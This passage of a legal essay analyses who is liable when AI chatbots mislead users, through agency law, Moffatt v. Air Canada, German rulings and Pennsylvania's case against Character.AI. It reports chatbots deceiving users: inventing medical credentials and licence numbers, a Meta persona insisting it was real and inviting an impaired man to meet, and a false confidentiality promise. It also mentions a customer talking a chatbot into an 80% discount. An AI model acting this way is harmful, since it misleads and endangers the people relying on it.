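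In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) treat agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent. They rely on limiting what software can access and training it to behave acceptably, and they want developers to include loyalty in that training. In an earlier paper, *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), they imagine a shopping agent that finds an item at $425 but buys it at $450 because its maker has a deal with the more expensive seller. A human agent who did this would breach her duty of loyalty.

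Clara would seem similarly disloyal if she favoured the company's revenue over Dan's health, but she speaks to him for the company, whereas the shopping agent works for the user. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper submitted to a 2026 AI conference, treats a customer who uses an airline's own booking agent as at most a third party. An agent owes loyalty to her principal, so if Clara were a human agent she would owe it to the company. Dan would need another source for a duty of loyalty to him, such as a statute or a professional relationship.

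### Software as the company's tool

In an article about the bots that copy websites to train AI models, Atkinson takes the opposite approach from Lior. He argues that a bot can't be an agent, so it must be a tool, and whatever it does is legally the act of the firm that deployed it, just as a construction worker is responsible for whatever his hammer hits. He adds that the firm would be bound even if bots were agents, so it gains nothing by arguing about their status.

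Courts have long taken this approach to contracts. Seng and Tan cite a 1933 American case about a coin-operated gas meter and an English one about a car park ticket machine. In both, the machine made the contract for its owner with no employee involved. A company doesn't have to honour every mistake, though. When a Singapore website sold laser printers far too cheaply, the court held that the automated confirmations had formed contracts, then set them aside because of the pricing error. Courts and tribunals have also begun to treat a chatbot's statements as the company's own.

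The theories would treat Dan's two complaints as follows:

| Theory | The refund promise | The medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Software as an "other actor" | Binds the company if its conduct led Dan to believe, reasonably, that Clara could offer refunds | No liability unless Dan can identify a legal wrong |
| Software as a legal agent (Chopra and White) | Binds the company if Clara had actual or apparent authority | The company answers for Clara's wrong, if software can commit one |
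| Employer analogy (Lior) | Little help, because employer liability concerns wrongs | The company pays, even if it was careful, when an employee's advice would have been wrongful |
| Lens or design guide (Kolt; Desai and Riedl) | No rule on who pays | No rule on who pays |
| Tool (Atkinson; DeMott; Seng and Tan) | The company's own promise | The company's own conduct, which may or may not have been wrongful |

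Dan would probably get his refund under any theory that deals with promises, because a company's representative might well offer a subscription refund. The choice of theory matters much more for the seizure.

The tool theory can make the company more directly responsible than agency would. Dan wouldn't need to show that Clara resembled an employee or that the advice fell within her job. The company couldn't argue that Clara had acted on her own, just as it couldn't argue this about a fax machine. California's AB 316 has a similar effect. According to Yao, it stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading the system's autonomy as a defence in itself. Dan would still have to prove the rest of his case.

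Dan would also have to show that Clara was the company's tool. The Restatement's comment refers to the persons who "use" a program, and Dan was using Clara too. A letter he asked a general assistant to draft would fairly count as his own, but it makes less sense to say that he used Clara to mislead himself. Where one firm builds the model and another offers the companion, a court may have to decide which firm was using the program, or whether both were. *Agents Aren't Agents* points out that the firms that train a model, host it and build products on it can all shape its replies.

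Some claims are harder to prove against a company that used a tool than against one that employed a person. Agency law can attribute an agent's knowledge to her principal, so if a human nurse knew that her advice was false, the company might count as knowing it too. A tool has no knowledge to attribute, and nobody at the company had seen Clara's reply. Dan would struggle to prove fraud, or any other claim that requires knowledge or intent, unless he could show that people at the company knew about similar replies.

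Even if the advice counts as the company's own, a court must decide how much care the company owed. *Who Is Liable When Agentic AI Causes Loss* treats this as a separate question, with possible answers ranging from strict liability, which requires no fault, to liability only for intentional wrongs. Atkinson's hammer analogy doesn't answer it. The blow is the worker's own act, but in an accident case a court would usually also ask whether he had been careless.

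Seng and Tan favour applying negligence law to injuries. Under that approach, Dan would have to show that the company didn't take enough care in choosing, testing, operating or monitoring Clara. Section 7.05 of the Restatement has a similar rule for human agents. H2O's casebook illustrates it with a business that hires a pizza driver knowing he likes to drive blindfolded. Dan would want to know whether the company had tested Clara with questions about medicines, and whether other users had already complained.

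Seng and Tan accept that proving this may require costly expert evidence, but they think courts can order companies to disclose how their systems work and can sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself. If the company had tested Clara thoroughly and the reply was a rare failure, Dan could lose, though he could still win under Lior's analogy.

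## When a chatbot's words count as the company's own

Courts and tribunals, first in Canada and then in Germany, have begun to treat a chatbot as its company's tool without asking whether it is an agent. The disputes concerned a refund, some medical titles and a publisher's reputation, so it isn't clear how far the rulings apply to companion chatbots.

### How Moffatt won

Jake Moffatt had no lawyer and didn't name a legal claim. The Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the complaint as one of negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that costs them money. Moffatt had to prove five things:

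1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
2. What it represented was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the representation negligently.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
5. The reliance caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Taken literally, this would also have meant that the airline wasn't liable for what its call-centre staff told customers. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission." Later accounts often attribute the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, but it is Rivers's paraphrase.

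Rivers answered that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", and that the airline was responsible for all the information on it, whether on a fixed page or in a chat. This made an agency analysis unnecessary, and the decision never mentions apparent authority.

In Moffatt v. Air Canada, the duty of care came from the ordinary relationship between a business and its customer. The chatbot's wrong answer linked to the page with the correct policy. Air Canada said that Moffatt could have found the right information there, but couldn't explain why a customer should trust one part of its website over another. Tribunal member Rivers also found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He didn't say what reasonable care would have involved, and the decision mentions no evidence of testing, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might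 have a stronger defense.

Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price, which established the loss. The award covered the C$650.88 fare difference, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them, so the decision doesn't settle whether a well-drafted term could protect a company.

### The doctors who weren't specialists

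Aesthetify, a company in Recklinghausen, Germany, offers cosmetic treatments. Its managing directors are doctors who appear in public as "Dr Rick and Dr Nick". On 3 April 2025, the chatbot on its website answered three questions about their qualifications. It described them as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, then in aesthetic medicine, then in aesthetic treatments, and each time offered to book an appointment. Neither man had completed specialist training, and the last two specialist titles don't exist.

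The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked Aesthetify to pay €260 in costs and to promise not to repeat the claims, with a penalty if it did. Aesthetify switched the chatbot off and had it changed, adding an instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained the word *Facharzt* (specialist doctor) and a filter that removed the word from its replies. The company admitted the error but refused to sign the promise, and the association sued.

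Aesthetify argued that the answers weren't its own conduct. It said that the chatbot worked autonomously by calculating probabilities and that no human had decided on these answers. An outside firm had built the chatbot and trained it on Aesthetify's web pages, which contained no false titles. Nobody could tell whether the question, the training data or a missing safeguard had caused the mistake.

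The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify on 12 May 2026, even assuming that the company had described the technology correctly. Under German unfair-competition law, a business's conduct includes what it does by technical means. The court relied on a 2021 decision in which the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, treated contracts generated by software as the act of the firm behind it. Aesthetify had likewise chosen to put a chatbot on its site and could limit how it answered. The court took the fact that the chatbot was easily fixed as proof of that control.

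The repair is weaker evidence than the court suggested, because a company can often block a mistake easily once someone has pointed it out, whether or not it could have found the mistake beforehand. However, the court concluded that Aesthetify would have lost even if it only had a duty to take reasonable precautions. People considering cosmetic treatment want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, and the company advertised the specialist titles of other doctors it had employed. It should therefore have expected the question and made sure the chatbot answered it correctly before launch. The court also rejected the argument that consumers know to check what chatbots tell them.

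The court left open whether a company is responsible for false answers that a user provokes with slanted questions, because the questions in this case were neutral. In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa describes a dispute that would raise the issue. A customer of a small British business reportedly spent an hour persuading its chatbot to raise its discount offer to 80%, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. The story comes from a Reddit post, so its details may be unreliable.

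The Hamm judgment is an injunction, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach. The court awarded the association its €260 but no damages, since the case involved no injured patient. The order is against the company, not the two doctors, although the law firm DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports in its headline that the doctors were liable.

The judgment may not stand, because the Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. DLA Piper wrote in mid-June that the case was on appeal. In its case note, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the law firm CMS reported only that the judgment wasn't final and that an appeal was allowed.

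### Google's search summaries

Sixteen days after the Hamm judgment, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, reached a similar conclusion about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown with its search results. Someone searched for a publisher's shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The summary answered yes and connected the publisher with unrelated companies. Its first source was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publisher.

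Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, and so had to act only once someone told it of an obvious violation. German courts had given search engines this protection because a search engine can't check every page it links to. The court refused to extend it to AI Overviews. The summary was Google's own statement because it had its own structure and wording and made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google could also have compared the summary with its sources without contacting anyone. The court added that if Google were treated as an intermediary, the publisher might have nobody to sue, because the people who wrote the linked pages had never made the false claims.

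The court mostly granted the publisher's request for an interim injunction. Users' ability to check the links didn't excuse Google, since a false headline can be unlawful even when the article corrects it. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, welcomed the ruling as the kind of accountability that AI needs.

### Laws against blaming the AI

California and Utah have passed laws to stop companies from blaming their AI. California's AB 316 bars both developers and deployers from arguing in their defense that an AI system acted autonomously. It took effect on 1 January 2026 as Civil Code section 1714.46. The law firm Baker Botts calls it "narrow but targeted."

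Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the bill's author, partly had AI companions in mind. In her office's announcement, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), she referred to cases in which AI had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide." In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with the argument she wanted to rule out, and it cited Air Canada's failed attempt as an example.

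TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The Senate amended it on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316*. Defendants can still present evidence about what caused the harm and whether they could have foreseen it, and they can argue that somebody else shares the blame.

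Suppose Dan, who stopped his epilepsy tablets on the advice of the companion chatbot Clara, sued in California. The company could still argue that Dan should have asked his doctor, that the firm that built the model was at fault, or that nobody could have foreseen Clara's reply. The last argument is hard to separate from the banned one, that the system acted autonomously, because unpredictability is much of what people mean by "autonomous". California's courts will have to decide how the two differ.

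In Utah, a company that breaks a consumer-protection law can't defend itself by showing that generative AI made the statement or committed the act. The rule first appeared in Utah Code (2024), and the current version, in Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), was amended in 2026. It covers only statutes that the state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces, so it wouldn't help Dan with an ordinary negligence claim.

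Utah also protects companies whose chatbots make clear throughout a conversation that they are AI, but only from penalties for failing to disclose AI use. If a therapy chatbot disclosed that it was AI but gave false information about its qualifications, and this broke a consumer law, the company still couldn't defend itself by blaming the software.

Neither state's law goes as far as the Hamm judgment. They remove an excuse, but they don't make a chatbot's statement the company's own.

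### American cases since June 2026

As of 15 June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no similar American decision. The following month, a court ruled on defamation, and a new lawsuit was filed that comes close to alleging apparent authority.

On 24 July a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, let the conservative activist Robby Starbuck continue his defamation suit against Google, according to Claims Journal (2026). Google's Bard chatbot had allegedly spread false sexual assault accusations against him and offered arguments for his execution. Adams said that the case might eventually raise new questions about AI, but that ordinary defamation precedents were enough at this stage. She did not decide whether Google was liable.

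Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its model. He says he learned this from the chatbot, which is poor evidence, since chatbots often give false accounts of how they work. Adams still declined to dismiss the theory before the parties had exchanged evidence. If Starbuck could prove the deliberate bias from Google's records, he would have evidence of human intent, which is missing when a company didn't know what its chatbot was telling people.

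The other case, *Craddock v. OpenAI*, was filed in federal court in California on 7 July. The plaintiff owns a bridal design business and paid for ChatGPT, which drafted confidentiality agreements that she says were defective. According to the Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026), she questioned ChatGPT's honesty from midnight until 5 a.m. one night and asked it to sign contracts promising to tell the truth and keep her information confidential. It produced what it called a binding electronic signature. She argues that the contract binds OpenAI.

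To win on apparent authority, she would have to show that OpenAI made it look as though ChatGPT could sign contracts for the company. She points out that OpenAI presents ChatGPT as an assistant and designed it to speak with authority in the first person. But people would normally expect an assistant that a customer pays for to help the customer, not to represent the company that sells it. She also proposed the contract, which makes it look more like a private bargain with the chatbot. Her misrepresentation claims avoid this problem because they concern OpenAI's own statements about what ChatGPT could do.

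### The comparison with apparent authority

Hinojosa thinks courts should apply apparent authority to customer-service chatbots, and can do so without changing the law or treating AI as a person. A business gives the chatbot its branding and an official role, and a customer can't tell which of the chatbot's promises the business has authorised. The article cites *Moffatt* in support, but Moffatt won on a different legal ground.

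| | Apparent authority | *Moffatt* | Hamm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the statement | An agent or "other actor" | The airline, through its website | The company, by technical means |
| What connects it to the company | The company's conduct made the speaker look authorised | The chatbot was part of the website | The company ran the chatbot and could control its answers |
| What the user must believe | That the speaker may act for the company | That the information is accurate | No individual belief needed; the claim must be likely to mislead an average consumer |
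| Reliance | Depends on the claim and the state | Reasonable reliance that caused a loss | Enough that the claim could affect a consumer's decision |
| Fault | None needed to enforce a promise; an injury claim needs a wrong by the speaker | The airline's carelessness | None needed for the injunction |
| Result | The company keeps the promise or pays for the wrong | Compensation for the loss | An order to stop |

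*Moffatt* and the Hamm judgment help users most by not requiring them to have thought about whether the chatbot had authority to speak for the company, which few companion users would do. Neither decision requires a court to find that the software itself committed a wrong.

Apparent authority would be better than misrepresentation for a customer who wants a promise kept. If it applied to the British discount, and the customer had reasonably believed the offer, the business would have to supply the goods at 80% off. A misrepresentation claim would only put the customer in the position they would have been in without the false statement, which might mean getting the deposit back. Moffatt's case doesn't show this difference because the tribunal based the damages on the discounted fare, so Moffatt received about what the promise was worth.

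The company's care can also affect its liability. An employer is bound by its sales staff's apparently authorised promises even if it trained them well, but under *Moffatt*, at least in principle, a careful company isn't liable for a chatbot's false answer. DLA Piper nevertheless reads the Canadian and German decisions as a sign that courts may in effect be holding companies strictly liable for chatbots on their own websites. That reading fits the Hamm judgment better than *Moffatt*, where liability depended on a finding of carelessness, though a brief one.

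### From airline fares to companions

The reasoning about control applies easily to a companion that a company makes itself. Clara's company wrote her character and decided how to filter her replies, so it had at least as much control as Aesthetify did. Hiring another firm to build the chatbot didn't help Aesthetify, because German law made it responsible for its contractor. The law firm Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* points out that this leaves companies with a risk they can't fully predict, since many will learn about a false answer only after the chatbot has given it.

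Even when a chatbot's words count as the company's own, it can be unclear what the company has claimed. When Air Canada's chatbot described a refund policy, customers could only take it as the airline's policy. A companion chatbot, however, speaks in character. If a character in a novel says that she is a doctor, the publisher is responsible for the book but hasn't claimed to employ a doctor. The argument that the company made the claim is stronger for Clara, because the company itself advertised her as a former nurse. Emilie's listing as a "Doctor of psychiatry" is harder to classify, since some users would see a fictional role and others an offer of expert advice.

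Many things companions say also aren't true or false in the way a refund policy is. Emilie's licence number was false and could support a misrepresentation claim. It would be harder to base one on a companion telling a lonely user that it misses him, or encouraging him to harm himself. A claim over such messages would have to be about the danger of the product or the company's lack of care. Brittain (2025) reports in *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* that a federal judge allowed the wrongful-death suit over Sewell Setzer to continue. That suit concerns a months-long attachment rather than a wrong answer.

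Hamm's point about foreseeable questions also applies to advisor personas. Anyone who offers a psychiatrist character should expect users to ask whether she is licensed, and a filter for that question would probably be as simple as Aesthetify's. Liability is harder to settle for companions that talk to someone for months. The user helps shape the character, sometimes deliberately, so companies will probably argue that the user provoked the harmful reply. The Hamm court left that argument open, and AB 316 still allows a defendant to argue that the user was partly at fault.

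The companies in these early cases also had little at stake. An employee represented Air Canada in a dispute over less than C$900, and Aesthetify had fixed its chatbot before the association sued. A company facing a claim over a death will bring expert evidence about what it tested and what it could have predicted. That evidence might not change whether the chatbot's words count as the company's, but it could well determine whether a court finds the company careless.

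The Munich ruling may be the most useful one for characters written by users. Google lost because its system had produced new claims, even though it drew on other people's material. By the same reasoning, Emilie's invalid licence number would be the platform's own statement if the model generated it, no matter who wrote her description. But an American court needn't follow a German interim ruling, and the publisher sued over its reputation, not as a user who had trusted the summary.

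## Who created the appearance, and how

Apparent authority depends on what the company did, so a claimant has to identify the company's own words or conduct and show that they led to the user's belief. This would have been easy in the Air Canada case, because the airline supplied everything the customer saw. On Character.AI, a stranger may have written the character, the company's software writes the replies, and the user steers the conversation.

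To hold Character Technologies to the advice of Emilie, the site's "Doctor of psychiatry", a user must have believed both that Emilie was a real psychiatrist and that the company was providing her services. Hospital patients usually think the hospital is treating them, but people don't think a phone company employs everyone they call.

### What the company contributes

Several features of a persona could give a user an impression of the company behind it, and different people supply them.

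| What the user sees | Who supplies it for a user-written character | What the user might infer about the company |
|---|---|---|
| Name and role label | The writer types it and the platform displays it | The platform accepts the character in that role |
| Picture | Usually the writer | Very little |
| Advertising | The company | The characters are lifelike, or good at what they do |
| Search results | The company's software | The platform offers this kind of help |
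| Memory of earlier chats | The company's software | Someone is keeping track of the user's case |
| Statements of feeling | The model, following the writer's description | The character cares, which has little to do with the company |

Businesses have traditionally given people apparent authority through job titles, but the business itself must give the title. Google chose the title of the "career coach" it offers with Gemini. By contrast, the law firm Dechert describes Emilie as user-created, which would mean a member of the public chose her title and the company only displayed it.

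In Emilie's case, the company probably contributed most to the appearance through its search results. When the state's investigator searched for "psychiatry", the site returned a large number of characters. A claimant could compare this with an Illinois hospital, which holds its emergency doctors out as staff just by offering emergency care without saying who provides it. However, a search function returns whatever matches the word, and a bookshop's catalogue would return novels about psychiatrists for the same search.

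Character.AI's advertising does little to help a claimant argue that the company held Emilie out as its doctor. The slogan "AI that feels alive" is about realism, not medical competence. State attorneys general complain that the company marketed the site as harmless entertainment while knowing that it was dangerous, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a blog post about their filing in the company's bankruptcy. That may be a serious charge under consumer law, but marketing the site as entertainment weakens the argument that the company presented Emilie as its doctor.

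Memory and expressions of affection have a similar drawback. They make a persona seem more like a real person, but an independent person who misses the user doesn't look like a company's representative.

### Pennsylvania's petition

Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies in the state's Commonwealth Court on 1 May 2026. A task force of 12 Department of State employees had been looking since February for chatbots that pose as licensed professionals. White (2026), in *A state task force is hunting for misleading AI chatbots*, reported that the department had received 18 complaints through its new reporting system and called the source of the Character.AI complaint "confidential."

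After one of Emilie's replies mentioned depression, the investigator asked whether she could assess him for medication. The reply described this as "within my remit as a Doctor." Later replies listed a degree from Imperial College London, seven years in practice, full registration in Britain, "a stint in Philadelphia" and an invalid Pennsylvania licence number, PS306189. Users had had about 45,500 interactions with Emilie by 17 April, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State. The petition doesn't define an interaction. If each message counts as one, far fewer people may have talked to her.

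Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act forbids anyone but a medical doctor to practise medicine, purport to practise it, or "hold forth" as authorised to practise it, whether by using a title such as "physician" or in any other way. The law firm Cooley (2026) thinks this is a low threshold for a violation, because a platform could break the law without providing anything like clinical care.

The state's theory is that the company itself practised medicine unlawfully. The petition doesn't call Emilie an agent, and it describes the company's part in two ways. In one paragraph, the state faults the company for "allowing" a character to talk to the public while posing as a doctor, which treats the company as permitting someone else's unlicensed practice. In another, the state alleges that the company practised medicine "through the use of" its AI system, which treats the software as the company's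 tool. The second description is close to how the Hamm court treated Aesthetify's chatbot.

Neither version requires proof that any user believed Emilie. This matters because the investigator was testing the software, so he probably could not have brought an apparent authority claim himself.

Character.AI declined to comment on Pennsylvania's lawsuit but pointed to its disclaimers in a statement, according to the Associated Press report *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI* (Levy, 2026). The disclaimers tell users that characters aren't real people, that what they say "should be treated as fiction", and that nobody should rely on them for professional advice. According to Dechert, one of the company's arguments is that a user who has been told a conversation is fictional can't reasonably claim to have relied on it.

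A lack of reliance would be a good defense to a claim for damages, but the provisions Pennsylvania is using don't require reliance. Because the disclaimers accompanied every chat, they would help the company more as evidence that it never held anyone out as a doctor.

The company could also use Emilie's description to argue that the conversation was role-play. "You are her patient" assigns the reader a part, as a role-playing game would. The investigator also talked to the characters through one he had created himself, so the company could say that one character asked another for her licence number. Some of Emilie's other visitors were surely role-playing too. Some may have been ill and looking for help, but the petition has no evidence about how many.

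Governor Shapiro's office announced that it was also seeking a preliminary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continued. The Commonwealth Court doesn't appear to have ruled on any of these arguments by early December 2026, when Character Technologies was already bankrupt.

### Whether a chatbot can vouch for itself

An agent's own boasts can't create her authority, so Character Technologies could say that Emilie's licence number proves nothing about the company.

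The obvious reply is that the company's own software produced the number, so no separate person made this boast. Courts disregard an agent's boasts because they want to bind the principal only by what the principal did.

The company could probably also have prevented its chatbot from inventing a licence. When White tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in the same way as the companion sites, none of them claimed to be a licensed medical professional. The developers' training and safeguards presumably explain the difference, although White's test was a journalist's check of about ten products, not a controlled experiment.

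But this reply makes the apparent authority claim unnecessary. If Emilie's words are the company's own, then the company itself falsely claimed to have a licensed psychiatrist, and a user who relied on that statement could sue over it directly, as Moffatt did. If Emilie is separate enough to be the company's apparent agent, then the words are hers, and the rule against self-created authority applies to them. A claimant can argue the two positions as alternatives but can't combine them into one stronger argument.

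An owner can, however, make a claim through an agent. If a shop owner tells an employee to introduce herself as the manager, that claim counts against the owner. Similarly, a company that instructs its model to play a former nurse has made that claim through the persona. This reasoning covers Clara, whose company advertised her as a former nurse. It's harder to apply to a licence number that nobody at the company told the model to produce.

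The company can counter that the user wrote the character and the model only continued it. White's experience with Replika supports this. The chatbot at first replied that it couldn't give medical advice and suggested a healthcare provider. It gave a false licence number only after White told it that it was a doctor. A user who does this can hardly complain that the company misled them into thinking the chatbot was a doctor.

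Emilie's case is different if the user who found her by searching and the person who wrote her are strangers. The user didn't choose the label and may not know who did. It also isn't clear whether the model invented the rest of Emilie's credentials, including the university, the years in practice and the licence, or the writer put some of them in the character's instructions.

The petition doesn't settle the point, but the company's records probably would, because the platform needs the writer's text to run the character. The answer would also matter under Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for content other people provide.

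Kindroid, one of the five sites that gave White a false licence number, said that its model will make up a plausible number for a physician character and can't look anything up in the state's register. Kindroid offered this as a defence, but it also admitted knowing that its product will invent a licence number when someone asks a doctor character for one.

Within agency law, the claimant's best route may be to show that the company knew about the appearance. Under the Illinois test, a hospital can be liable for an appearance created by a doctor if the hospital knew about it and went along with it. Character Technologies warned users not to rely on characters for professional advice, so it evidently expected some of them to try. Cooley cautions that a company's disclaimers may serve as evidence that it knew the law. According to Bot Mutiny, several states had also investigated Character Technologies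 over chatbots posing as licensed professionals, among other things, and had tried to reach an agreement with it before the bankruptcy.

The company could argue that knowing about doctor characters in general isn't the same as knowing about Emilie, one of more than 18 million characters. That argument is weak because anyone can find doctor characters by typing one word into the company's search box. A claimant who proved that the company knew would still need to show that it tolerated the appearance of a doctor working for Character.AI, not just of a doctor.

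Another invented claim fits apparent authority better. Two consumer groups, the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, tested a therapist character on Character.AI. Jones (2026) reports in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that one of its replies was "Anything you share here stays just between you and me".

A Character.AI character's promise of confidentiality is a promise about the company's behaviour, because the company, not the character, stores the conversations. A human counsellor at a clinic would normally have apparent authority to make that promise. On Character.AI, the claimant would still have to find something the company did, apart from the reply itself, that made the character look entitled to make it.

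### A persona Meta made itself

Meta, the owner of Facebook, created the chatbot persona "Big sis Billie" itself, so it can't say that a user wrote it. Meta introduced the chatbot in 2023 in the style of an older sister, and made it with the celebrity Kendall Jenner. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey, had talked to a later version on Facebook Messenger. A stroke nearly a decade earlier had left him impaired, and he had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood.

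Billie's messages became romantic. The chatbot repeatedly assured Wongbandue that it was real and invited him to an apartment in New York, giving a street address and a door code. In March 2025 he set out in the dark with a suitcase to catch a train. He fell near a car park in New Brunswick, injuring his head and neck, and died on 28 March after three days on life support. Meta declined to comment on the death but told Reuters that Billie wasn't Kendall Jenner and didn't purport to be.

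The address Billie gave resembles Emilie's licence number, since both are details a model supplies to fit its role. But Meta chose Billie's name and sisterly manner, and offered her inside its own messaging app. Reuters obtained Meta's internal standards for chatbots, which did not restrict bots from telling users they were real people or proposing to meet them. If Meta's own rules allowed Billie to say she was real, she wasn't acting as a rogue agent when she said it.

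A claim based on apparent agency would still run into trouble, because Wongbandue apparently didn't think Billie represented Meta. He thought she was a woman in New York. Section 267 of the 1958 Restatement, the rule on physical injury, applies when someone relies on the care or skill of a business's apparent agent, but Wongbandue relied on a real person being there to meet him. His family would do better to argue that Meta itself gave him false information or offered a dangerous product, since neither claim depends on whether Billie seemed to be anyone's employee.

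Apparent agency fits best when the company creates the persona and gives it a professional role. Clara meets both conditions. Her company wrote that she used to be a nurse, and a subscriber who asks her about tablets is relying on the skill the company advertised. The company could still object that a former nurse who is now a friend isn't offering nursing care.

### Which firm is the principal

Several firms can contribute to one persona. The franchise cases help determine which of them may be liable, because courts in those cases consider who controlled the work and whose name the customer trusted. In *Miller*, the sapphire case, McDonald's had to face a jury on both grounds, although another company owned and ran the restaurant.

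The model developer comes first in the chain. Some companion apps run on a model rented from another firm, which may set conditions of use and may be able to cut off the app's access. These conditions are a looser form of control than McDonald's food-handling rules and inspections. Users may also never learn whose model an app runs on, and a company they've never heard of can't have led them to believe anything. The developer is therefore a poor candidate for principal, though it may still be liable for defects in its own model. When Sewell Setzer's mother sued Google along with Character Technologies, Google denied having designed or run Character.AI.

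The platform is a much stronger candidate. It exercises more control than McDonald's did, because McDonald's told the franchisee's staff how to prepare food, whereas Character Technologies' software conducts the conversation itself. This also distinguishes the platform from the Willamette Spine Center, whose name was on the building where an independent surgeon leased space. A landlord doesn't perform its tenants' operations, but the platform generates every reply its characters give.

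The platform has a stronger argument on appearance. McDonald's wanted its restaurants to look alike, so a customer who buys a Big Mac in Oregon expects what McDonald's serves everywhere. Character.AI attracts users because its characters are all different, and a user who has talked to a vampire, a footballer and a psychiatrist on the same site has less reason to think the company is vouching for any of them. Control could support a claim of actual agency, as it did in *Miller*, but that claim would face the objection that software can't be an agent.

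The character's author is more like a supplier of material than a franchisee. A franchisee pays to sell the brand's product and follows its manual, whereas the platform neither hires nor instructs the people who write characters. Authors could be responsible when they write a character for their own purposes, for instance a doctor character that promotes supplements they sell.

An author can also use the name of a real organization. If a user creates "Dr Lee of Riverside Hospital" without asking the hospital, the hospital isn't liable, because it did nothing to create the appearance. But if it learned that patients were relying on Dr Lee and did nothing reasonable to warn them, the patients might have an argument under section 2.05, the estoppel rule.

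The last possibility, and the easiest case for apparent authority, is an outside deployer, such as a clinic that puts an AI doctor on its own website. Patients see the clinic's name, come for its services and have no reason to know which contractor built the software. The clinic is much like the hospital in *Gilbert*, and the Hamm court had no difficulty holding Aesthetify responsible for a chatbot that an outside firm had built. Emilie's case is hard partly because it involves no such business.

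A claimant may be able to hold more than one firm liable. In *Miller*, McDonald's could be liable even if the company that ran the restaurant was liable too. Firms that share responsibility for a persona can use their contracts to decide which of them finally pays, provided they are still solvent when the claim arrives.

### When the platform is sold

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Earlier that year, the company had agreed to settle five lawsuits, including the one over Sewell Setzer's death, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report reprinted by Egypt Independent. Those settlements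 leave no final court decision on whether the company was responsible for what its characters wrote.

On 2 December the company announced the winners of its auction in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC bid over $32 million in cash and other consideration for the brand, the website, the apps and the AI models. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million and reports that state regulators are pushing back before a December court hearing. Disney will pay $20 million, partly for a permanent but non-exclusive licence to some of the technology. If Disney used the technology to make its own characters, it would be a much more recognisable principal than Character Technologies was.

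A bankruptcy filing normally halts lawsuits against the company, but federal law makes an exception for governments enforcing their regulatory powers. Pennsylvania's case could therefore continue in principle, especially since the state wants an order and not money. But an order against Character Technologies may achieve little once another company runs the site. If the buyer kept Emilie online, Pennsylvania could argue that the buyer was now practising medicine without a licence.

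In a notice filed on 14 October, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia asked that any buyer of Character.ai remove characters that present themselves as therapists, doctors or lawyers. They also pointed out that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary safety changes. The 48-page draft sale contract contained none of the states' nine conditions, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. The bankruptcy judge could still add conditions to the order approving the sale.

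People with injury claims are in a weaker position than the states. Buyers in these sales usually take the assets free of old claims, so someone harmed by a character before the sale would probably have to claim a share of whatever the old company has left. Proving that Character Technologies was the principal would then get them no more than that share.

The sale also gives the therapist character's promise of confidentiality some practical importance, because the assets included users' private conversations. A privacy safeguard in bankruptcy law applies only if the company promised not to transfer its users' data, and Bot Mutiny reports that Character.AI's privacy policy made no such promise. If the character's promise bound the company, users could argue that the sale breaks it. But a court probably would not treat one chatbot reply as company policy, especially when the written policy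 contradicted it.

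## Whether the user's belief was reasonable

Even if the company created the appearance of authority, a claimant has to show that she believed it and that a reasonable person in her position would have believed it too. Users can hold several beliefs about companion and advisor chatbots, and the doctrine of apparent authority protects only some of those beliefs.

| What the user believes | Example | Does apparent authority protect the belief? |
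|---|---|---|
| The persona is human | Thongbue Wongbandue thought Meta's "Big sis Billie" was a woman in New York | No, because a real person may represent nobody but herself |
| The persona is qualified | A user trusts Emilie as a psychiatrist | Only if the user also thinks the company is providing her skill |
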